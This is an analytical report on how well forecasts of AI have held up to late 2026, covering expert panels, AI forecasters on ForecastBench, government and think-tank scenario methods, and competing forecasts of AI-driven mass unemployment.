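The panel's clearest surprise has been in mathematics. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (August–September 2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. OpenAI released a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Claude and Levent Alpöge's proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians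 confirmed the 17-million-line proof with several proof-checking programs.

The question's wording explains part of this miss. Many who gave low probabilities pointed out that the prize can't be awarded until at least two years after a solution is published, so they may have been forecasting the award. But in summer 2026, a few months before the event, top human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the problems that year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, says that one week before the proof, forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035.

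The panel's questions about adoption and impact have later deadlines. For example, the median expert expects AI to use 4% of US electricity in 2027, and AI-discovered drugs to make up 1.6% of sales of recently approved drugs that year. Until the outcomes are known, the panel mainly shows what experts believe and how fast they revise their views.

### AI systems as forecasters

If people forecast AI badly, AI systems might do better. The institute compares them with people on a benchmark called ForecastBench. Each round has 500 questions. A program generates half of them from data such as share prices, and the rest come from prediction markets and similar platforms. The institute scores forecasters with a version of the Brier score that adjusts for the difficulty of each question, so it can compare AI systems with 39 superforecasters who answered a different set of questions in July 2024.

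In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The margins of error are wide, so the data cannot rule out a meaningful gap between the systems and the superforecasters in either direction.

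Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts were two years old and that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. The criticism is fair, although the benchmark uses the median of the group's forecasts, which is usually much more accurate than one person's. Good Judgment also points to a Financial Times test on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market, which superforecasters have consistently beaten.

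A more serious problem is that forecasters see the market's price for each market question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how well someone would do by copying that price. On the benchmark's scale, always answering 50% scores 50 points and copying the price scores about 71. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. Of the 527 forecasters in the data, nearly all AI systems, 442 did significantly worse than copying. None did demonstrably better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. The institute's baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, so nearly all their apparent skill on these questions came from the market.

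AI systems have also done well in open competition. In September 2026, one won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, warns that these results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. Professional forecasters were still well ahead of AI systems in Metaculus' quarterly contests in July, according to Good Judgment.

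The best AI systems now probably match strong individual forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. It is still unclear whether they match a team of superforecasters. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should make the comparison fairer.

Even this milestone came earlier than most people expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports panelists' estimates, made in February 2026, of when AI would beat the superforecasters on the benchmark. The median was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had simply extended the trend, which pointed to parity in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. Beating the superforecasters is harder than matching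 them, but extending the trend again gave a better forecast than people's judgement did.

AI systems are still not good at forecasting AI. The 5% forecast for the Millennium Prize problems came from both AI systems and people. When the institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they were also significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute's experts say that telling a model to assume fast AI progress does not help, because it raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what would follow.

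### Is capability easier to forecast than adoption or impact?

The AI Digest survey suggests that benchmark scores are easier to forecast than revenue or public concern. For four of the five benchmarks, respondents expected between 57% and 96% of the improvement that happened, and for the fifth they expected almost twice the actual improvement. They expected 44% of the actual growth in revenue and seven times the actual increase in public concern. But the revenue forecast was only somewhat worse than the forecast for Cybench, one of the benchmarks, and benchmark forecasts have an advantage unrelated to skill, because scores cannot exceed 100% while revenue has no such limit.

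State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions since 2018, 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The predictions up to the 2024 edition scored as follows, with half credit for those that were partly correct.

| Topic | Predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, including adoption and products | 10 | 75% |
| Policy | 6 | 67% |
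| Research | 16 | 63% |
| Hardware | 8 | 44% |
| Investment | 4 | 38% |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 38% |

Here predictions about industry did slightly better than those about research, though one more wrong prediction about industry would nearly close the gap. The predictions also differ in difficulty, and the forecasters chose which ones to make. The low scores for investment and geopolitics rest on only four predictions each, but low scores make sense in these areas because a single company or government can decide whether a deal or a new rule happens within twelve months.

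Many of the wrong predictions got the direction right but missed the date. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become part of the trade war between the United States and China. The 2019 report marked this wrong, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. The prediction would have helped a firm decide whether to secure a second chip supplier, but a firm that bet on the year would have lost.

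Judging by these records, forecasters can predict scores on an existing benchmark a year ahead better than they can predict public opinion, large deals or geopolitics. There is little evidence that adoption is harder to predict than capability over the same period. The tournament's three-year forecasts of capability were worse than most of the one-year forecasts on other subjects.

### Do forecasters always underestimate AI?

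Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

The Navier–Stokes problem fits this pattern. In January 2025, the head of Google DeepMind said that the company was close to solving a Millennium Prize problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and gave a timeframe of "a year or year and a half". Panelists who gave high probabilities often cited the statement, while those who gave low ones mostly ignored it or dismissed it as company talk. OpenAI released its solution about 20 months after the statement. The prediction was wrong about which company would solve the problem and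 a few months too early, but it was much closer than the panel's median forecast.

Some forecasts erred in the other direction. AI 2027 predicted faster progress overall than occurred, the AI Digest respondents' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, and both greatly overestimated public concern. *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name, found that AI revenue in spring 2026 was well below the essay's figure of roughly $100 billion a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose above $47 billion in May, which narrowed that gap.

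Forecasters who expect the world to change as slowly as it usually does have underestimated AI's abilities. Those who expect a rapid transformation have been closer on abilities but have often expected society to respond sooner than it did. Revenue is an exception, since even the very optimistic AI Digest respondents predicted only about half the actual amount.

Astral Codex Ten describes two explanations for the underestimates. The first is that they are all the same error. Abilities in different areas improve together, so a forecaster who misjudged the pace from 2022 to 2026 was wrong about everything at once, and might do better over the next few years. The second is that good forecasters usually start from historical frequencies and adjust a little, which works badly for AI, while reasoning from a large idea such as scaling laws works unusually well.

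The evidence is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, but it supports the simple correction of extending recent trends. Forecasters could have avoided several of the worst errors this way, including those on Cybench and on AI's progress at forecasting. Adding a fixed amount to every AI forecast would have improved the revenue forecasts but made the forecasts of public concern even worse.

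### What short records say about 2035

These records can help a planner decide how much room for error to leave over the next year or so. For instance, a firm whose plan depends on AI companies' revenue a year from now should allow for at least twice the revenue that well-informed people expect.

These track records are much weaker evidence about forecasts for 2035. Nearly all the questions with known answers come from a period in which people did most AI research. If AI's contribution to research grows as it does in the AI Futures Model, someone who predicted 2025 perfectly by extending trends could be badly wrong about the 2030s. Forecasts that the trends will slow have not been properly tested yet either. Many of the errors so far may also come from one misjudgement of the pace, so dozens of answered questions do not amount to dozens of separate tests.

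Planners also can't simply adopt the long-term views of the people with the best short-term records. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy on the tournament's early questions and their views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Predicting a 2024 benchmark result correctly requires some knowledge of AI and attention to trends, but a forecast for 2100 depends much more on beliefs about politics, war and the limits of technology.

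The tournament's next group of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The answer will test forecasts made eight years ahead, almost as far as 2035 is from today.

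## How should forecasters present what they cannot predict?

Forecasters can report their uncertainty about AI as a probability range, a conditional forecast, or a set of scenarios without probabilities. A range works for a quantity that somebody will measure. A conditional forecast helps when a decision might change the outcome, and scenarios help when experts cannot agree on the odds even roughly. Most questions about AI in 2030 involve all three situations, so forecasters usually need more than one form.

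### What a decision-maker can do with each

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January forecast of the longest 50% time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. A software firm that would have to change how it reviews code once agents can do 40-hour tasks could budget for a one-in-five chance of needing to do so by the end of the year. By early March, Cotra considered the range much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. A forecast of "rapid progress" would have been too vague for anyone to catch such a mistake so early.

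How useful a range is depends on how the quantity is measured. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, Newsroom America reports, so its figure for December may not be quite the quantity that Cotra forecast.

Decision-makers also tend to ignore ranges, because they can't learn from a range what their own choices would change. Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening is little help in judging whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance. They want forecasters to ask conditional questions instead, such as how fast AI would progress under different investment or diplomatic strategies.

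But a conditional forecast can mislead anyone who reads it as the effect of a decision. Suppose that danger from AI is high in one out of five possible futures, and that governments cap the size of training runs in 80% of those futures but in only 5% of the others. Suppose too that a cap always halves the chance of a serious accident, from 40% to 20% where danger is high and from 4% to 2% elsewhere. A perfectly accurate forecaster would then give a 16% chance of an accident if governments impose a cap, and only 6% if they don't. The cap looks harmful because governments mostly impose it when things are already dangerous. Forecasters can avoid this by asking about the chance of an accident with and without a cap at the same level of danger.

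A minister cannot work out how much to spend from scenarios without probabilities, but the Government Office for Science suggests three other ways to use them. Officials can test a policy against every scenario, choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there, or ask what an unexpected shock would do to their plans. In one of the office's example shocks, governments and leading developers agree on safety checks for AI, then find that nobody can test a general system in all its uses.

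### How the UK government builds scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) explains the method, which the office developed in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They grouped 27 uncertainties into five: capability, access to AI systems, safety, use, and relations between countries. For each of the five, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes in 2030, which gives 32 combinations.

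The team then compared each outcome with every outcome of the other four uncertainties, 40 pairs in all, and removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted on these, and the office chose the five that seemed most diverse and interesting. The team wrote full stories only at the end, when it put back the detail that the two-outcome scheme had removed.

The office left new UK government action out of the scenarios so that departments could test their own policies against them. It also deliberately left out largely benign futures. Both choices make sense for testing policies, but they mean the five scenarios are not a fair sample of what might happen.

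Part of the 2023 scheme is already out of date. At the lower end of its capability scale, AI in 2030 would still work by "call and response" under human supervision. Agents now carry out long, multi-step jobs, so AI passed that level years before 2030. In the June 2026 update, even the lowest capability score corresponds to systems substantially better than those of 2026.

The update scores six uncertainties from 1 to 5. A high score means wider access to leading AI systems, safer systems, deeper adoption, more replacement of workers or more cooperation between countries.

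| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The scores make the scenarios easy to compare. For example, AI is equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, but far more people lose their jobs in Transformation Economy, where most firms automate jobs that people can do remotely. In Augmented Growth, most firms use AI to produce more and keep people involved in most tasks. The office added Augmented Growth to balance risks and opportunities better than the first set of scenarios did.

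Six uncertainties with five possible scores allow 15,625 combinations, so the builders' judgement about which ones to describe matters enormously.

### A consistency check with three uncertainties

A smaller example shows how that judgement works. Take capability, adoption and labour displacement, with two outcomes each. The eight combinations need two rules.

- Rule A: AI cannot replace large numbers of workers if firms make only limited use of it.
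- Rule B: if AI becomes highly capable, firms will use it widely and give it a lot of autonomy.

| Capability | Adoption | Displacement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Low | Keep; close to Slow Burn |
| Low | Limited | High | Remove under rule A |
| Low | Deep | Low | Keep |
| Low | Deep | High | Keep; Open Frontier comes nearest |
| High | Limited | Low | Remove under rule B |
| High | Limited | High | Remove under either rule |
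| High | Deep | Low | Keep; close to Augmented Growth |
| High | Deep | High | Keep; close to Transformation Economy and Take-Off |

Rule A is almost a matter of logic, though a few very large employers could be exceptions. Rule B is a prediction about how firms behave, and it excludes a coherent future in which AI is highly capable, firms make little use of it and most people keep their jobs.

The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume something like rule B, because more reliable systems should have more uses and win more trust. It adds that adoption could be low despite high capability if access is restricted, or if legal, cultural and organisational barriers persist, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs. But none of the five scenarios describes this combination, since adoption scores 4 or 5 wherever capability scores 3 or more.

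The missing future looks a lot like 2026, when AI can do some long tasks but most US businesses still do not use it at all. In May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model completed some tasks that take skilled people about 16 hours. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that such a record would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control.

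The omission also hides a risk. Sarma and colleagues describe a case in which AI improves very quickly inside laboratories while the economy hardly changes. Some researchers find this especially worrying because outsiders would see little of the progress until developers released the new systems. A government that watched adoption and employment for warnings would notice nothing unusual.

The reverse combination, low capability with very deep adoption, is missing too. Progress could slow in 2027 while companies spend the next decade reorganising around the systems they already have, much as factories did around electric motors. Open Frontier, with an adoption score of 3, covers this case only partly.

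Gaps like these can grow when others reuse a set of scenarios. The UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios to test its own plans. It took advanced AI as given and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, because it thought the main question was how the health system would use AI. This was a reasonable way to save effort, but it meant the department started from three futures with adoption scores of 4 or 5, even though a health service might well have excellent AI available and struggle to use it.

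### The OECD's four trajectories

In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a paper by Hobbs and colleagues that sets out four trajectories for AI, using evidence up to October 2025. Unlike the British scenarios, the trajectories cover only what AI can do. Hobbs and colleagues score AI against nine human abilities, including language, creativity and handling objects.

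| Trajectory | AI in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but needs detailed instructions and checking |
| Progress Slows | Does clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days |
| Progress Continues | Does many professional computer tasks that take people a month |
| Progress Accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at thinking tasks and sets its own intermediate goals |

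The paper gives no probabilities, and the experts consulted for it had little confidence in their own ability to predict the pace. But it gives reasons for and against each trajectory, more systematically than the British report does. For example, progress may stall because larger models bring smaller gains than developers expected, but researchers have regularly found better algorithms in the past and would probably find some more by 2030. Readers can use such arguments to form at least a rough view of the odds.

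AI has already exceeded part of the lowest trajectory, Progress Stalls. Hobbs and colleagues assumed in that scenario that AI would level off at double its measured task lengths, which put the limit at 4 hours for software tasks and 3 hours for difficult mathematics, both at 50% success. By mid-January, according to Cotra, Claude Opus 4.5 had a software time horizon of about 5 hours, so AI had passed the software limit before the paper came out. Claude Opus 4.6 went far past it in February, and even the lower end of METR's very wide interval for that model was above 4 hours. In mathematics, AI has since solved problems that people had failed to solve for generations.

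In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus warns against reading too much into the 16-hour result for Mythos, because it concerns only software tasks and only 50% success. The 50% success rate does not defend the OECD's limit, which uses the same standard. The restriction to software is more important, because Progress Stalls also has limits of 3 minutes for tasks on a computer, 4 minutes for navigating websites and 3 minutes for controlling a simulated robot arm, and rapid progress in software does not show whether AI has passed those.

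AI progress could still stall in 2027, but at a much higher level. Planners preparing for a stall should therefore redraw the lowest trajectory from what AI can do today. They should probably raise the next-lowest trajectory too, since agents can already do some well-defined software tasks that take people a day or two, roughly what the OECD described for 2030 if progress slows.

The trajectory became outdated so quickly because it allowed for only one more doubling. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, AI would have reached that limit by the following summer even without acceleration. The British office, which published four months after the OECD, did not include a plateau at today's level among its possibilities.

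### Scenarios with dates and definitions

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, defined its outcomes more precisely. CFG's *The future of AI* contains five scenarios with two endings each, written as dated stories. CFG narrowed 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions. For instance, "automated AI R&D" means AI can make the whole research process at least three times as fast, and a "clear front-runner" is a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors.

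Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations. Instead of judging each one, CFG ruled out pairs and triplets of answers. Ruling out one pair removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total, so a single questionable rule has a large effect. One of CFG's rules excludes an escalating AI race between the United States and China unless AI can already automate research. That seems too strict, because a government might start racing when it expects automated research, well before anyone achieves it.

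CFG also left out some futures that it considered plausible. Because misuse seemed more relevant to policy, it dropped futures in which anyone can download powerful models but nobody misuses them on a large scale. This choice is defensible for a set of ten endings, but someone who counted the endings to estimate the danger of such models would get a badly biased answer.

Dates make scenarios easier to check. In the Plateau scenario, capabilities level off during 2026 and funding for very large training runs runs out. But the largest technology companies increased their capital spending, and in November Kinniment and colleagues still found rapid improvement in abilities relevant to AI research. Plateau has therefore failed on its original schedule, though CFG was right that coding agents would become routine in software teams.

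CFG also estimated scores on RE-Bench, the test of machine-learning research. It started from 0.75 in 2024 and assumed gains of roughly 0.05 to 0.1 at a time in its slower scenarios. In Takeoff, the fastest scenario, the score reached about 1.2 by the end of 2025. The actual result was 1.13, much closer to Takeoff than to the slower scenarios. CFG calls its figures illustrations, not predictions, but the comparison still gives readers a reason to take the faster scenarios more seriously, though CFG never gave them probabilities.

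### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Critics object that nobody can show scenarios without probabilities to be wrong. The Government Office for Science, for example, expects the future to contain elements of all five of its scenarios and perhaps to move from one to another. Almost anything that happens in 2030 will fit that description, so the office will have little chance to learn from its mistakes.

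The critics' other main objection is that detail can make a scenario more convincing, even though each added detail makes it less probable because one more thing has to come true. If a scenario has ten elements, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole scenario has only about an 11% chance. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in the early 1980s that people often judge the more detailed story to be more probable. In one experiment, a group of professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union than another group gave to a break in relations for any reason.

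Readers may also invent their own probabilities. Progress slows or stalls in two of the four OECD trajectories and in two of the five British scenarios. Someone who treats the scenarios in each set as equally likely would infer a 50% chance of a slowdown from the OECD set and a 40% chance from the British one, though neither body gave such an estimate.

Defenders reply that a false probability does more harm than none, because it looks like knowledge. Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, describe the approach taught at Oxford, in which a good scenario is "plausible, not probable". They want scenarios to challenge the "ghost scenario", the future that managers take for granted but have never written down. Managers who hear that an uncomfortable future has a 5% chance may stop thinking about it. CFG considered giving likelihoods but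 left them out so that policymakers would pay attention to each possibility and the decisions that lead to it.

Past forecasts of AI give the defenders some support. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, and results on tests such as MATH fell in the far upper tail of their predicted ranges. Anyone who had planned only for the likely part of those ranges would have been unprepared. But the experiment also shows why numbers are useful, because without probabilities nobody could have determined that by the second year the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated while the superforecasters were still too low.

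Scenario builders make probability judgements even when they give no numbers, because they remove combinations they consider implausible. In 2023 the British office cut 32 combinations to 13 largely in this way. Someone who can say that one future is too unlikely to include can usually say whether another is closer to 5% or 50%. The estimate may be poor, but stating it lets readers question it.

Researchers could test whether scenarios improve decisions by randomly assigning similar teams to plan with scenarios, with probabilities or with neither, and later comparing what they decided. The company cases that Ramirez and colleagues describe are much weaker evidence. Managers at the Finnish food company Fazer, for instance, came to see climate change as a threat to the crops they buy as well as a reason to cut emissions, but with no comparison group, we can't tell whether an ordinary strategy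 meeting might have led them to the same view. Two of the four authors also worked at the companies they describe. The British office reports that other departments regularly ask for its scenarios, which shows that officials want them but not that the scenarios improved their policies.

The best solution is to separate scenarios from probabilities. Forecasters can describe a detailed scenario without giving it a probability and still estimate the probability of the broad class it belongs to, as the appliedAI Institute did for the pace of AI progress over the next three years. They can add conditional forecasts, such as the chance that unemployment exceeds a certain level if AI can do most remote work by 2029. They can also name a few measurements, with dates, that would make each scenario more or less credible. A planner who distrusts the probabilities can ignore them and still use the scenarios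 to test a plan.

### RAND's advice to forecasters

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts of advanced AI to decide which futures deserve preparation. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The comparison helps only up to a point, because a ministry cannot prepare fully for everything. As Sarma and colleagues recognise, anyone can defend almost any amount of precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe. Even a rough probability helps limit this, because it lets a planner compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it is likely to prevent.

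Sarma and colleagues also suggest telling decision-makers how solid each kind of evidence is. They rate trends in compute and investment as highly robust, the continued success of scaling laws as moderately robust, and predictions of specific dates or economic effects as weak. The ratings measure how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how well it predicts dates. They also give a high rating to the shared shift of surveys, markets and models towards earlier dates for AGI. That rating seems generous because, as they warn, forecasters read one another's work and often rely on the same trends.

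As signposts, they propose tracking AI's reasoning on unfamiliar problems, the share of AI research it performs, its measurable effect on productivity, the cost of training runs, and abilities that matter for national security. They want explicit triggers for reassessing a plan, but they warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and many other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, but none of them alone changed policy dramatically. People also disagree about what reaching a threshold means. A sensible compromise is to agree in advance on the measurement at which people must meet to reconsider the plan, and to leave the response open until then.

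Such measurements need frequent updates. In one part of their report, Sarma and colleagues describe AI as well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, but in another they note that a Google model scored about 85% on it in February 2026. They argue that yearly reviews will be too slow if AI advances quickly, and that forecasters may have to work more like financial analysts, who combine many imperfect signals and revise their estimates as new data arrive. They also want regular forecasting tournaments on questions that resolve within six to 24 months, so that forecasters build a track record while the long-range questions remain open.

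Sarma and colleagues' most important proposal is independent testing of the models behind influential forecasts. Small teams usually build these models, and outsiders have rarely tried to reproduce the results, check the code for errors or vary the assumptions systematically. The proposal asks other researchers to do all of this, to build rival models on different assumptions, and to construct cases in which a forecast would fail. Kwa's review of the AI Futures Model, for example, revealed that its dates depended heavily on one uncertain parameter.

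Testers should not depend on the companies whose future is being forecast. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not learn this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. A forecaster who uses a company's scores should tell readers who paid for the test and who had seen the questions.

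## How well supported are forecasts of mass job loss?

There is good evidence that AI can do a growing share of office work, but little evidence so far that this leads to mass unemployment. To predict mass unemployment, a forecaster also has to assume that firms will adopt AI and cut staff instead of producing more, and that the people laid off will not find other work. In the worst forecasts, those people then spend less, which eliminates more jobs. People who agree about the technology often disagree widely about these later steps.

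### Two forecasts of at least 10% unemployment

In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several warnings from business leaders. Amodei said only that this "could" happen, so a lower rate in 2030 would not prove him wrong.

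Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is more specific. It is written as an investment memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak. Citrini calls it a scenario, not a prediction, and is certain that parts of it will not happen.

Share prices fell after Citrini's memo appeared on 22 February. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the memo alarmed investors, and notes that Citrini was known for spotting AI and weight-loss drugs early as investments. It is hard to know how much of the fall the memo caused, because another alarming essay about AI had drawn 85 million views (Fortune, 2026). The fall shows that investors feared the scenario, or feared how other investors would react, but it does not show that the scenario is likely.

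Both forecasts imply that the number of unemployed Americans would more than double. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) puts the US labour force at 170.5 million, of whom about 6.9 million were unemployed. An unemployment rate of 10% would mean 17 million unemployed, and 20% would mean 34 million. To reach Citrini's rate by June 2028, the number of unemployed would have to grow by about 550,000 a month for 19 months. That would be a faster rise than in the recession that began in December 2007, when the unemployment rate took 22 months to go from 5% to 10%.

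### The steps from capability to unemployment

The effect on unemployment is roughly the product of several fractions. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Step | Milder case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can do | 40% | 60% |
| Share of that work that firms give to AI | 50% | 70% |
| Share of the saved labour that firms turn into job cuts | 50% | 70% |
| Share of displaced workers who stay unemployed | 30% | 50% |
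| Added to the unemployment rate | 3 points | 15 points |

Starting from 4%, unemployment would reach 7% in the first case and almost 19% in the second, although no single assumption even doubles.

The first step has the best evidence, at least for software work. But Citadel Securities (2026), a trading firm that published the best-known reply to Citrini, points out that much physical, supervisory and regulated work is still expensive to automate.

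Adoption is slower, and only a quarter of US businesses use AI. Citrini argues that the companies most threatened by AI will adopt it fastest, because waiting is too risky for them. The economist Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, agrees that software may change quickly but expects inertia to slow change in most other industries. In Mint, he gives the example of automatic telephone exchanges, which were possible in the 1920s but did not replace the last human operator in the United States until the 1980s.

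Citadel also argues that the supply of compute would limit job loss. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more compute than is used now, so the price of compute would rise, and firms would stop replacing people once AI cost more than they did. This limit applies while demand for AI grows faster than supply, but it may not last long. Citrini imagines a $200-a-month agent that does the work of a $180,000-a-year product manager. If such an agent existed, its price would have to rise more than 75-fold before the manager was cheaper.

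Adopting AI does not have to lead to job cuts, but a firm whose programmers become twice as productive will need all of them only if customers want twice as much software. So far, demand seems to have kept up. Job postings for software engineers were 11% higher in February than a year earlier, according to Citadel. Even Citrini accepts that this usually happens, as when cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run and banks opened so many more that the number of tellers rose for 20 years.

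The effect on jobs also depends on the price of AI. Rajan argues that if a few AI companies can charge high prices, they and their shareholders will keep most of the gains. If competition keeps AI prices down, businesses that use AI can cut their own prices and expand, which creates jobs elsewhere. Rajan thinks current trends favour competition.

After earlier waves of automation, displaced workers moved to tasks that machines could not do. Citrini's best argument is that AI may learn the new tasks as well. Its example is a product manager who loses a $180,000 job, searches for six months and ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. But this person is employed again, and if most displaced office workers took worse jobs, unemployment could stay low while pay fell, both for them and for the people they now competed with.

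One precedent is "Engels' pause", a period in early industrial Britain when output per person grew but wages stagnated. Lichtenberg reports that some of Citrini's more sympathetic readers see this as the better comparison. Stagnant wages seem a more likely harm than 10% unemployment, and they would barely show up in the unemployment rate.

### Citrini's spending loop

In the last step, job losses reduce spending, which leads to more job losses, in a loop that Citrini says has "no natural brake". AI improves, companies lay off staff and spend part of the savings on AI, and the former staff buy less. The companies that sell to them then protect their profits by replacing more staff. Citrini estimates that white-collar workers account for half of US employment but about three-quarters of discretionary spending, so a 2% fall in their employment would cut that spending by 3% to 4%. The damage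 would not be visible for two or three quarters because laid-off workers would draw on their savings. Later, loans to software companies would go bad and even reliable borrowers would struggle with their mortgages.

Normally, weak sales would also slow investment in AI. Citrini replies that companies will pay for AI with money they save on wages. In its example, a company cuts its spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million, so its total costs fall from $105 million to $90 million.

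But the $30 million that employees lose goes to other people and firms. AI suppliers receive $15 million, and the other $15 million goes to the company's owners as profit or to its customers as lower prices. Suppose the former employees spend $24 million less, while those who gain the money spend or invest $18 million of it. Demand then falls by only $6 million. The loop would run without limit only if each round of job cuts led to another at least as large. Citrini does not estimate how large each round would be relative to the last, so its claim that there is "no natural brake" is an assumption.

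Citadel makes a similar point with national accounts. If measured output rises, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must also rise, because the accounts measure the same output both as production and as spending. This is a good objection to "Ghost GDP", Citrini's term for output that appears in the accounts but never circulates through the economy. But the objection does not rule out a slump in which output and spending fall together, and in Citrini's scenario the economy shrinks in 2027.

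Citadel argues that a lasting collapse in demand would require much faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no government response, almost no new investment and unlimited growth in compute. These conditions are somewhat too strict, since a few million layoffs in well-paid jobs could start a recession long before AI replaced nearly everyone. But governments would probably respond to a recession. Rajan expects pressure for generous unemployment support whatever the cause of the job losses, though he warns that very generous support would raise the wages employers have to offer and so reduce hiring. He also sees a danger, which Citadel does not discuss, that dominant AI companies will be unable to repay their enormous debts if governments limit their profits.

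### Citrini's claims about 2026

Most of Citrini's crisis takes place in 2027 and 2028, but the memo includes enough detail about 2026 for a first check.

| Citrini's scenario for late 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The S&P 500 comes close to 8,000 in October | 7,693 on 29 October |
| Unemployment does not yet jump | 4.0% in November |
| Real wages fall for most of the year | Pay rose 3% in the year to November, and prices about 3.7% |
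| Job openings drop below 5.5 million | 7.7 million in October |
| There are 1.7 unemployed people per opening | About 0.9 in October |
| The yield on ten-year government bonds starts falling from 4.3% to 3.2% | 5.04% on 4 December |
| Growth in new contracts at the software company ServiceNow slows to 14%, and its shares fall 18% | Subscription revenue grew 21%, and the shares fell about 27% |

Judging by the closing figure in 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow (NOW) Leads the Session's Decliners With a 26.53% Drop* (2026), the scenario was close on the stock market boom. It was badly wrong on job openings. The Los Angeles Times' *More jobs are open, but hiring remains sluggish* (2026) reports that openings in October were the highest since May 2024. Even at their low point in March, there were 6.9 million. Citrini also expected job postings in finance to fall sharply by the end of the year, but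 financial firms accounted for three-quarters of October's rise in openings, according to NDTV Profit's *US Job Openings Rise To Highest Since 2024, Layoffs Drop* (2026).

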